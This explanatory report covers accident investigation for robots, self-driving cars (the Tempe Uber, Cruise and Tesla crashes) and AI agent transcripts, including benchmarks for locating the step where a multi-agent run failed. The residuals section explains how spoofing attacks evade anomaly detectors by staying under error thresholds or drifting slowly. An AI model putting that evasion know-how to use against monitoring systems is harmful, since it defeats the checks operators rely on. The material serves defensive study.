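In a staged accident the organisers know what happened, so they can check the investigators' answer, which is rarely possible after a real accident. The exercises also exposed practical faults, such as the missing heartbeat, that nobody had noticed on paper. There were too few exercises to show how often such investigations succeed. No second team investigated the same accident without the recorder, so the exercises cannot measure how much the recorder helped. Repeating a scenario wouldn't fully solve this. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues expect the recorded data to differ even between formally identical scenarios, because the robot responds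 to what people do (*Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*). The volunteers also didn't risk losing a job or a lawsuit, as real witnesses might.

### Residuals

A virus and a broken part can make a robot misbehave in the same way. To find out that something is wrong at all, engineers often use the residual, which is the measured output minus the output that a model of the system predicts:

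*r* = *y* − *ŷ*

Suppose a drone has been flying east at 5 metres per second for 20 seconds. The model predicts that the drone is 100 metres from its starting point, but the GPS receiver reports 112 metres. The residual is 12 metres, which needs an explanation if ordinary GPS error stays below 10 metres.

The receiver may have developed a fault that adds 12 metres to each reading. An attacker may be spoofing it, which means feeding it false signals, so that it reports a position 12 metres too far east. To see why the residual cannot separate the two, write the reading as the true position *x* plus an error *b*:

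*r* = (*x* + *b*) − *ŷ*

The formula gives the same residual whatever caused *b*. If *x* and *ŷ* are both 100 metres and *b* is 12 metres, the residual is 12 metres whether the receiver is failing or someone is feeding it false signals. A working receiver would give the same residual if a tailwind had carried the drone 12 metres further than the model predicted.

A careful attacker can avoid causing a large residual. According to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), false shifts of up to 10 metres look like ordinary GPS error, and most defences ignore them. Slow changes are also hard to catch. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that residual detectors respond well to sudden jumps but raise no alarm for a long time when a sensor drifts.

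Many drones use each GPS reading to correct their model's next prediction of position. Suppose the GPS error grows by half a metre every second, and each second the drone corrects its prediction by a quarter of the residual, the gap between the reading and the prediction. The residual levels off at 2 metres, where the half-metre correction matches the new error. After a minute the GPS reading is 30 metres wrong and the prediction is about 28 metres wrong, but the residual is only 2 metres. A slowly failing sensor would leave the same trace.

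A second sensor can narrow the possibilities. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) points out that sensors measuring the same physical process should be consistent with the way the system moves. If a downward-facing camera also puts the drone at 100 metres, the tailwind is an unlikely explanation and the GPS reading is probably wrong, though the investigator still doesn't know why. If an attacker can alter enough sensors, even the drone's true position may be impossible to recover.

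### Experiments on telling attacks from faults

Some methods look at how a disturbance enters the system. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, simulated a system with two changing quantities. An attacker who takes over its single control channel can push the two quantities only in the ratio 3 to 2, while the fault they modelled pushes them in the ratio 2 to 5. A filter estimates the unknown push from the difference between the system's behaviour and a model's. The method then computes

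*M* = (distance from the attack line) − (distance from the fault line)

where each line contains every push that the attack or the fault could produce. A push of (2, 5) lies on the fault line and 3.05 units from the attack line, so *M* is +3.05 and the method labels it a fault. A negative *M* means an attack, and zero means that the two are indistinguishable.

Roy and Dey tested the method on one fault and one attack, and it labelled both correctly once the filter had settled. For the first 0.2 seconds of the fault, *M* was zero or negative, so an early reading would have missed the fault or mistaken it for an attack. They report no error rate, and two runs are too few to estimate one. Even if both had been randomly chosen real incidents, getting both right would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with an error rate as high as 78 per cent.

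The method also assumes that a fault and an attack never occur together and that nobody has tampered with the sensors. Roy and Dey show that if an attacker can reproduce a fault's effect through the control channel, the attack cannot be told apart from the fault. In their example, a second, independent control channel would let an attacker produce any push, including any that a fault could cause.

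Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, put one detector beside the controller and another beside the machinery. They prove that, under their model, faults and attacks on the data leave different combinations of residuals in the two detectors, and their simulations support this. An investigator could use such a method only if both detectors were installed before the accident.

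*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs and Physical Measurements* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds software evidence for the control of small power sources such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries. Its method starts from the suspicious measurement named in an incident report and traces backwards through the control program to find where the value came from, and forwards to the commands it influenced. It then compares the events on that path with known patterns of faults and attacks.

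They tested it on five case studies covering false data, system faults and corrupted program memory. One covers conditions in which the method may identify the wrong cause. Five selected cases can't give a reliable error rate either, but the approach is closer to what an investigator needs. For the drone, an investigator would check whether the false position came in through the receiver or another program changed it afterwards. If nearby drones all reported the same 12-metre shift at the same moment, a broken receiver would be unlikely, though interference without an attacker might still be possible.

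Better error rates will require better data. Ahsan and colleagues note that real failures are rare, so there are few examples for training and testing. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026) reports that public control data for drones are limited and mostly concern network security, and that several earlier studies never tested their methods on physical drones. Until someone measures error rates on real machines, an investigator should use these methods to locate a disturbance but should look for separate evidence before blaming an attacker.

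### Recovering evidence from a robot without a recorder

Most investigators will have to work with whatever the robot stored, which can be a great deal. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports finding more than 8.4 gigabytes of telemetry logs, maps, camera images and crash dumps (copies of a program's memory from the moment it failed) on a Hookii Neomow lawnmower. These files may still lack the command or decision an investigator needs, because the manufacturer did not choose them for investigations.

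Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs for vision, planning and movement exchange messages. *Volatile memory forensics for the Robot Operating System* (2018) is about the evidence in a robot's working memory, which is lost when the power goes off, as it is with a software agent. The paper defines robot forensics as obtaining, preserving and documenting evidence from robot-related crimes. Investigators may not know at first whether an accident involved a crime, so they need to preserve the same evidence either way.

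Dividing a robot's software into separate programs also makes the cause of a failure harder to find. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on software for autonomous heavy vehicles, cites a study of 221 bugs in seven ROS systems, in which failures often involved several communicating programs even when the repair changed only one file. An investigator who finds the program that sent a bad movement command should therefore check the messages it received before concluding that it was at fault. Some diagnostic tools look for the cause by rerunning a simulated scenario with altered conditions, which requires enough information to rebuild the scenario. The system described in the 2026 paper uses only the incident recording.

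### What injury records show about cause

Official records of robot injuries are a poor guide to how often each cause occurs. For a 2020 survey, Winfield and colleagues searched the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's records since 1984 for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents, all involving injuries and 29 of them fatal. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, more than twice as many in a shorter period. The keyword search clearly missed cases, and neither total separates accidents caused by a faulty controller from those caused by a missing guard or a worker's mistake.

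A Finnish study in the same survey examined 25 severe accidents involving robots or similar machines between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal. Only about 20 per cent happened during undisturbed automatic operation. Many happened while someone was dealing with a disturbance, and inadequate safeguards were a significant cause. Typically, the robot moved in a way the worker did not expect.

A robot's movement is "unexpected" if the worker did not anticipate it, whatever the cause. The robot may have been following its program exactly, responding to a bad sensor reading or obeying a command from someone else, and an injury report that records only the movement is not enough to establish which. The figures also come mainly from factory robots, which usually work inside safety cages, so they are of little use in estimating how often a care robot or a delivery drone will hurt someone, or why.

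## Reconstructing crashes of automated vehicles

Car crash investigators often have the records that robot injury reports lack. A self-driving car may store what its sensors detected, how its software labelled each object and what braking commands it sent. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

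### Combining data, measurements, video and witnesses

The operator told investigators that she had put her own phone in her purse and that, moments before the crash, she was attending to the tablet on which Uber had operators log unusual events. That would have made Uber's equipment the distraction, but the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. A streaming service's records showed her account playing a television show throughout the trip, and a camera inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down at the spot where she had put a phone.

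Video can also mislead investigators, as the recording from the car's forward-facing camera did by making the road look darker than it was. The pedestrian appears in it only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that no driver could have seen her in time. A police test and the NTSB's own observations of the street lighting showed that the road had been brighter. For the test, four days after the crash, the police repeated the scene at the same hour. An officer in similar dark clothes stood near the pedestrian's path holding a bicycle, and a second officer, driving the Volvo at 5 mph, could see the first from 637 feet (194 metres). The second officer knew where to look, so 194 metres overstates how far away an unsuspecting driver would have seen the pedestrian.

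From the scene measurements and the car's data, an investigator can work out how long an attentive driver would have had to react. The Volvo came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the point of collision, at roughly 44 mph (19.7 metres per second). Police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 g, or 9.0 metres per second squared. The distance it needed to stop was

*d* = *v*² / 2*a* = 19.7² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21.5 metres

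That leaves 52.5 metres to travel before braking, or about 2.7 seconds at 19.7 metres per second. The NTSB gives 1.9 seconds, because it subtracted the time needed to stop from the time left before impact. This method is stricter than necessary, since a braking car slows down and would have reached the pedestrian's path later than the Volvo did. With either figure, an attentive driver would probably have had time.

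### What the recorders keep

| Recorder | What it keeps | How much it keeps | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder under US federal rules | Speed, braking, throttle, seat belts and air bags around a crash | Five seconds before the crash, at two readings a second; a rule adopted in December 2024 raises this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second in future cars | The owner, and others with the owner's consent, a court order or a legal exception such as a federal safety investigation |
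| Storage system under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping | The times at which the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre | About 2,500 events, meant to cover some six months of use | Depends on national law |
| Manufacturer's own logs | Sensor readings, object labels, predicted paths, planned actions and video | Whatever the manufacturer chooses | The manufacturer, often with its own software |

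An event data recorder can show that a car did not brake, and the UN system can show whether a person or the software was driving. An investigator usually needs the manufacturer's logs to learn why the software did not brake.

The Volvo in Tempe had two sets of records. Its factory-fitted modules kept between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact, while Uber's logs covered the whole trip. The NTSB compared the two and found that they matched on the car's movements. It could not check Uber's object labels against Volvo's modules, which did not record any. Investigators built their timeline from data and playback that Uber supplied. Without the company's cooperation, they might have had only the few seconds recorded by Volvo's modules.

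### The Tempe crash second by second

The system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The timeline below combines the system's log with the video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian; system labels her a vehicle outside the car's path |
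| 5.2 | 44.6 | New label: unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | New label: vehicle, not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Still a vehicle; system predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Label switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | New label: bicycle, not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Still a bicycle; system predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
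| 1.5 | 43.8 | New label: unknown object, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | New label: bicycle in the car's path; steering round it is no longer possible; system starts a one-second hold on braking |
| 1 | 42 to 43 | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Hold ends; alarm sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator steers left, which switches the system off |
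| 0.7 after | 37 | Operator brakes |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough. In the terms Ezell and colleagues use for agents, this was a failure of understanding rather than observation. Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the positions it had already recorded, so it could not infer that she was steadily crossing the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for that situation.

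Several design decisions then limited what the car could do. Uber had added the one-second hold because the system raised false alarms and might otherwise brake violently without need. After the hold, the system would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely within its limit of 0.71 g, not merely to make an impact less severe. When the hold began, the pedestrian was about 22 metres away. At the Volvo's physical limit of 0.92 g, stopping would have taken about 21 metres, plus the distance the car covered while the brakes took hold. Full braking at that moment would have reduced the 39 mph impact to a low speed or perhaps prevented it.

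Uber had also set Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted. After the crash, Uber's engineers fixed both problems.

The operator was the remaining safeguard. She looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB calls her inattention a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails.

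The pedestrian was crossing outside the crosswalk, despite signs directing people to use it, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated impairment. Investigators could not tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would slow down. The brick pattern on the median strip she came from looked like a path, and the city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

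Uber's poor supervision made the operator's lapse more likely and harder to catch. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. The company had no safety department or formal safety plan.

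The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's lack of supervision as contributing factors. That ranking is the Board's judgement and does not follow from the timeline alone, because an attentive operator, software that kept the pedestrian's earlier positions or Volvo's own braking system might each have prevented the death.

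### The Cruise crash: three events with different causes

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports. Exponent timed events from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian:

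| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph without braking; Cruise car is in the next lane at 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Cruise car stops |
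| 1.83 | Cruise car moves off again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | Cruise car comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

The Nissan's collision had human causes. The pedestrian entered the crosswalk against a red light and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan's driver hit her and fled. The police report cited both of them, with the driver "most at fault".

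The cause of the second impact is disputed. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian once the Nissan had thrown her into its path. The Cruise car's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not consider that possibility when planning the car's route. Exponent lists this as a contributing factor. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid its initial impact with the pedestrian.

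Nobody disputes that the car's own behaviour caused the dragging. The software located an impact by the last known position of whatever the car had hit. Just before contact, the car's body hid all of the pedestrian from the relevant lidar sensors except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software classified the impact as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, whereas after a side collision the car was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it drove on to find a better place to stop.

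Exponent calls the software's mistaken detection of a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. But by its own account, the car should have stayed where it first stopped if either error had been avoided, so the map error seems just as necessary to what happened. Exponent also found that the software's unstable labelling of the pedestrian did not affect what the car did after the impact, because the software treated everything except a large vehicle the same way. Unstable labels had been central to the Tempe crash, so an investigator who assumed the same cause here would have fixed the wrong problem.

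The car made its final stop because of the wheel-speed fault, not because it had detected a person. The pedestrian's legs remained visible to one of its cameras throughout, but the software never tracked them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* adds that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by operating more cautiously, for example by making the car wait for a remote employee's approval before moving after a collision with a pedestrian. The company's operating rules would then also be a cause, but Exponent's terms of reference did not cover them.

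Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on data that Cruise supplied. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2024) noted that the published analysis was heavily redacted and that Exponent was known for working with defendants. The findings about the dragging are more credible because they count against Cruise. The finding that the second impact was probably unavoidable favours Cruise, and outsiders cannot check all the reasoning behind it.

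### What Cruise showed the regulators

Cruise had a 45-second video of the crash from nine cameras. It had no sound, and the dragging was visible in only one of the nine pictures. By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Staff then briefed a series of officials:

| Audience | What Cruise showed on 3 October | Did Cruise raise the dragging? |
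|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | No |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator | Full video, which kept freezing; Cruise sent the file that afternoon | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed | No |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Full video, without connection problems | Yes, according to Cruise employees |
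| News organisations | A clip that left out the dragging | No |

Cruise staff planned to let the video "speak for itself" and to answer whatever questions followed. This relied on officials to ask the right questions when they did not know what to look for. Cruise's deputy general counsel had described the dragging as the "biggest issue candidly" while preparing for the NHTSA meeting, but the company's press team was still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

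The DMV said the video it saw ended at the car's first stop. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended the meeting recalled showing the full version. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer confirmed that he had the full video and shared his screen, but could not establish which version he played. Quinn Emanuel judged that he had probably played or tried to play the full video, and that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing the dragging.

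Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although NHTSA's rules required a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise submitted the first on 3 October. The second, a week later, repeated the account and stated that there were no updates. A paralegal had prepared both, and nobody reviewed the second before it went out. Only the third report, on 3 November, described the car "pulling the individual forward".

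There was also evidence outside the car's computer. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled. A Cruise engineer pointed out that anyone could tell the car had moved by comparing its video with footage posted online. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) says that the contractors who monitored the cars remotely seemed to know of the dragging almost at once, but the evidence for this is weaker. According to interview notes, one of them heard bumps and another saw the car pull over, and Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them.

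Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and bad judgement but no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but no regulators. In a November 2024 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The DMV's later request to Cruise is a good model for other investigators. The DMV asked for all nine camera views, from 60 seconds before contact until the police told Cruise to disable the car. If a company chooses where a video begins and ends, it can leave out a cause of the crash even if it doesn't alter the footage it provides.

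### Recovered data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. Accounts differ even on the car's speed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* gives roughly 62 mph, and Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives 65.

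Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist. An independent researcher then recovered the data, and in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek, a trade publication openly critical of the company.

Evidence about what a car detected can change the question a jury has to answer. According to Quimbee, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians. The plaintiffs could therefore ask why the car neither stopped nor got the driver's attention in time, and whether Tesla had led drivers to expect that it would. If Autopilot had detected none of them, the dispute would have been about the limits of its sensors.

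In August 2025, the jury assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla, which made the company responsible for about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Because the jury was dividing fault, the 33 per cent does not measure how much of the crash Tesla caused. The verdict also does not show how much the recovered data contributed to that figure, because jurors heard about Tesla's marketing too and no other jury has decided the case without the data. The sanctions could not have influenced the verdict, since they came two months later.

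Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the case was pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber urges the court to throw out the verdict and to reject any duty on carmakers to adopt non-standard features. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) challenges only the punitive award, partly on the ground that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also sided with Tesla. If the court orders a new trial, another jury could divide the fault differently based on much the same data.

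### Would another driver have avoided the crash?

Investigators can test a possible cause by simulating the crash with a different driver or system in control. A later section describes edited replays of a language model, which follow the same logic.

Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with its own emergency braking switched on and no response from the operator. Because the pedestrian's exact movements were unknown, Volvo tried 20 combinations of walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Physical tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, support Volvo's finding. In those tests, a standard Volvo XC90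 either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Uber also simulated the crash, using software from six months later. The newer software detected the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time, which shows that Uber's changes would have worked that night. But Uber had made those changes with this crash in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

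Whether a human driver would have avoided a crash depends heavily on how quickly that driver is assumed to react. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human would probably also have hit the pedestrian in San Francisco. It assumed that drivers take 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop. A human driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts.

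This calculation has the same weakness as the NTSB's 1.9-second figure, because it requires the driver to have stopped by the moment the Cruise car actually arrived. Elsewhere in the report, Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided contact by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact. A human driver with the same brakes would therefore have had about 2.1 seconds to respond to the first collision.

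| Driver's response time after the Nissan's impact | Braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 1.4 seconds before contact | Stops short of her |
| 2.0 seconds | 0.9 seconds before contact | Just stops short of her |
| 2.5 seconds | 0.4 seconds before contact | Hits her at a lower speed |
| 3.0 seconds | 0.1 seconds after contact | Hits her at full speed |

Exponent's conclusion holds for most of the response times in its range, but not for the fastest. The 1.5 seconds in the first row is Exponent's own figure for how quickly most drivers respond to an obvious hazard directly ahead. The result also depends on which event the driver responds to. Some drivers would not brake for a collision in the next lane and would react only when the pedestrian landed in front of them, which would be too late with any of these response times. A more cautious driver might have slowed on seeing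 her standing in the Nissan's path, almost two seconds before it hit her, and then even a three-second response would have been quick enough.

An investigator who reports only that "a human would have hit her too" hides these choices. A better report would give the result for several response times and starting points, as in the table, and explain what kind of driver the relevant law or safety standard uses as its benchmark.

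### What US crash reports can show

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order also covers some crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. The reports alert the regulator to crashes it might otherwise miss, but they are weak evidence of cause.

Companies write the reports on their own crashes, often before they have finished investigating, and NHTSA does not verify each account before publishing it. Cruise's first two reports show how much such an account can omit. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold parts of a report as confidential business information. A company whose cars transmit data after every impact will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints, and so will report more. NHTSA's order does not require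 companies to report miles driven, so a crash rate cannot be calculated from the number of reports alone. In June 2025, NHTSA narrowed the reporting rules and gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, so totals from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

A count of crashes also doesn't show who caused them. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the fatal crash in Tempe. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and a pedestrian vandalised the stopped car in two. In the remaining two, the Uber car struck something, and in one of those the operator had taken control to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

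The reports are more useful for spotting patterns that deserve investigation. In October 2024, NHTSA began examining whether Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. The inquiry followed four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. By July 2026, according to Electrek, NHTSA had escalated the inquiry to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles, one step short of forcing a recall.

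An inquiry of this kind compares many crashes under similar conditions, so it can find a weakness that no single crash would prove, but it cannot show that the weakness caused a particular crash. A car may hit a pedestrian in fog because the software failed to detect her, because the driver overrode the software, or because she stepped out when it was too late for anyone to stop. Investigators still need the data from that car to determine which explanation is correct.

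## Finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong

A transcript is a software agent's closest equivalent to a crash recorder. A long transcript may contain hundreds of steps, and the damage often appears after the step that caused it.

### Building the timeline

The investigator first turns the transcript into a timeline with one row for each action. Each row lists the time in UTC, the agent that acted, the input it had received, what it did and the result. The investigator then adds entries from other records, such as a database server's log, to the same timeline and marks their source.

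Suppose the parts distributor also uses two agents to reorder stock. A planning agent decides what to buy and a buying agent places the orders. The company has 40 brake pads left and wants at least 200. The supplier sells them in boxes of 50, so the right order is four boxes.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | Reads the stock file and works out that the company is 160 pads short |
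| 2 | Planning | Looks up the pads in the supplier's catalogue |
| 3 | Planning | Tells the buying agent to order 160 boxes |
| 4 | Buying | Checks that the supplier has 160 boxes |
| 5 | Buying | Places the order, which the supplier will not cancel |
| 6 | Buying | Tries to pay, and the bank refuses because the amount is over the limit |

If the planning agent had asked for four boxes at step 3, the purchase would have gone through. The buying agent followed its instructions, but the only error message appears in its part of the log, at step 6, so anyone searching for errors would start there.

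### The decisive step

Step 3 is the decisive step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define this as the earliest action whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τᵢ* be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step *i*. The decisive step *d* is then

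*d* = min { *i* : *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τᵢ*) = 0 }

Ordering four boxes at step 5 would also have saved the purchase, which is why the definition specifies the earliest such step. The formula assumes that each correction leads to one outcome, but a language model may continue differently each time, so an investigator has to estimate how often the corrected run succeeds.

*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, also marks two moments after the decisive step: the point of no return, after which the run never recovers, and the first visible sign of trouble. The three moments fall at steps 4, 7 and 14 in its example, and at steps 3, 5 and 6 in the brake-pad case. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) located the decisive step in 47 failed coding runs by restarting the agent from different points. The decisive step came a median of 28 per cent of the way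 through the run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. Seven of the runs gave no explicit sign of failure after the agent's first edit. An investigator who reads only the last few steps before an error message will therefore often miss the cause.

Other researchers define the step differently, and the definition can change which agent gets the blame. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, and treats a mistake as recoverable if a later agent has the job of catching it. If the buying agent was supposed to check quantities against stock, the decisive step moves from step 3 to step 4, and the buyer becomes the responsible agent. Anyone who names a step in a report should say which definition they used.

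### Automated attribution since 2025

Reading long transcripts is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to find the error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the first widely used test of this, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, each labelled by hand with the responsible agent and the decisive step. They tried three methods: giving the model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time and asking whether the error was there, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step. The agent is easier to identify because it usually acts many times, so a model that picks the wrong step can still pick the right agent.

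Results have improved since then. The most demanding test of long runs is *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The paper also proposes a method that retrieves suspicious steps, then checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction.

| Test | Model doing the attribution | Best accuracy, agent or role | Best accuracy, exact step |
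|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 results | Models of the time | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, five existing methods retested in 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Not compared here | 36.4% |
| Seeing the Whole Elephant | GPT-4o, able to rerun steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, all 1,140 runs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA Bench, 200-run sample | GPT-5.6 Sol for the role, Kimi K3 for the step | 64.5% | 31.5% |

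The five retested methods include all three from 2025, and each scored at least 30.4 per cent on finding the step. Much of the gain on Who&When therefore seems to come from better models. Specialised tools have also helped. *AgenTracer* presents a small model trained for this task that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18 per cent. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) presents a method that outperformed those based on language models without generating any text.

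The same five methods scored only 2.8 to 13.2 per cent on LongRCA Bench. The decisive step in its runs comes a median of 48 steps before the end, which leaves a lot of later activity to search through. Its tasks also differ, so length may not explain the whole drop. In one run, a travel-planning agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the total for two nights. A later check corrected a different mistake in the budget but not the hotel price. The 51.1 per cent score for identifying the responsible role is only 10.8 points higher than the 40.3 per cent that always naming the most common culprit for each type of task would score.

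Some scores also reflect how researchers built the test. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on its customer-service runs. Most of those agents had given up before finishing, and the convention was to label the point where they stopped as the failure. A replay could identify an action that had put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures. When an agent fails by leaving something out, there may be no wrong action to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that on each benchmark it examined, a predictor that never compared one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1.

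On this evidence, a model correctly identifies the exact step about one time in three, so investigators should treat its answer as a suggestion of where to start reading, not as a finding.

### What missing inputs cost

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21 per cent of its cases, nobody could reliably attribute the failure from those outputs alone. To measure how much the missing inputs matter, they used a relay between the agents and the language model to record every request and reply. They collected 220 failures from three systems: Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task; Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under an orchestrator; and SWE-Agent, a single coding agent. Three experienced developers labelled the failures using the complete records.

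Chen and colleagues then gave GPT-4o tools for looking up individual steps, and withheld parts of the record:

| Record supplied | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata (the task, the agents' set-up and the system's design) | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Accuracy in finding the step rose from 17 per cent in the bottom row to 30 per cent in the top row, which they describe as a 76 per cent improvement, in relative terms. Missing inputs lowered accuracy more than missing metadata did, and both affected finding the step more than finding the agent. An investigator of a product like OpenClaw, which does not save the full context it sends to the model, lacks much the same information as GPT-4o did in the lower rows.

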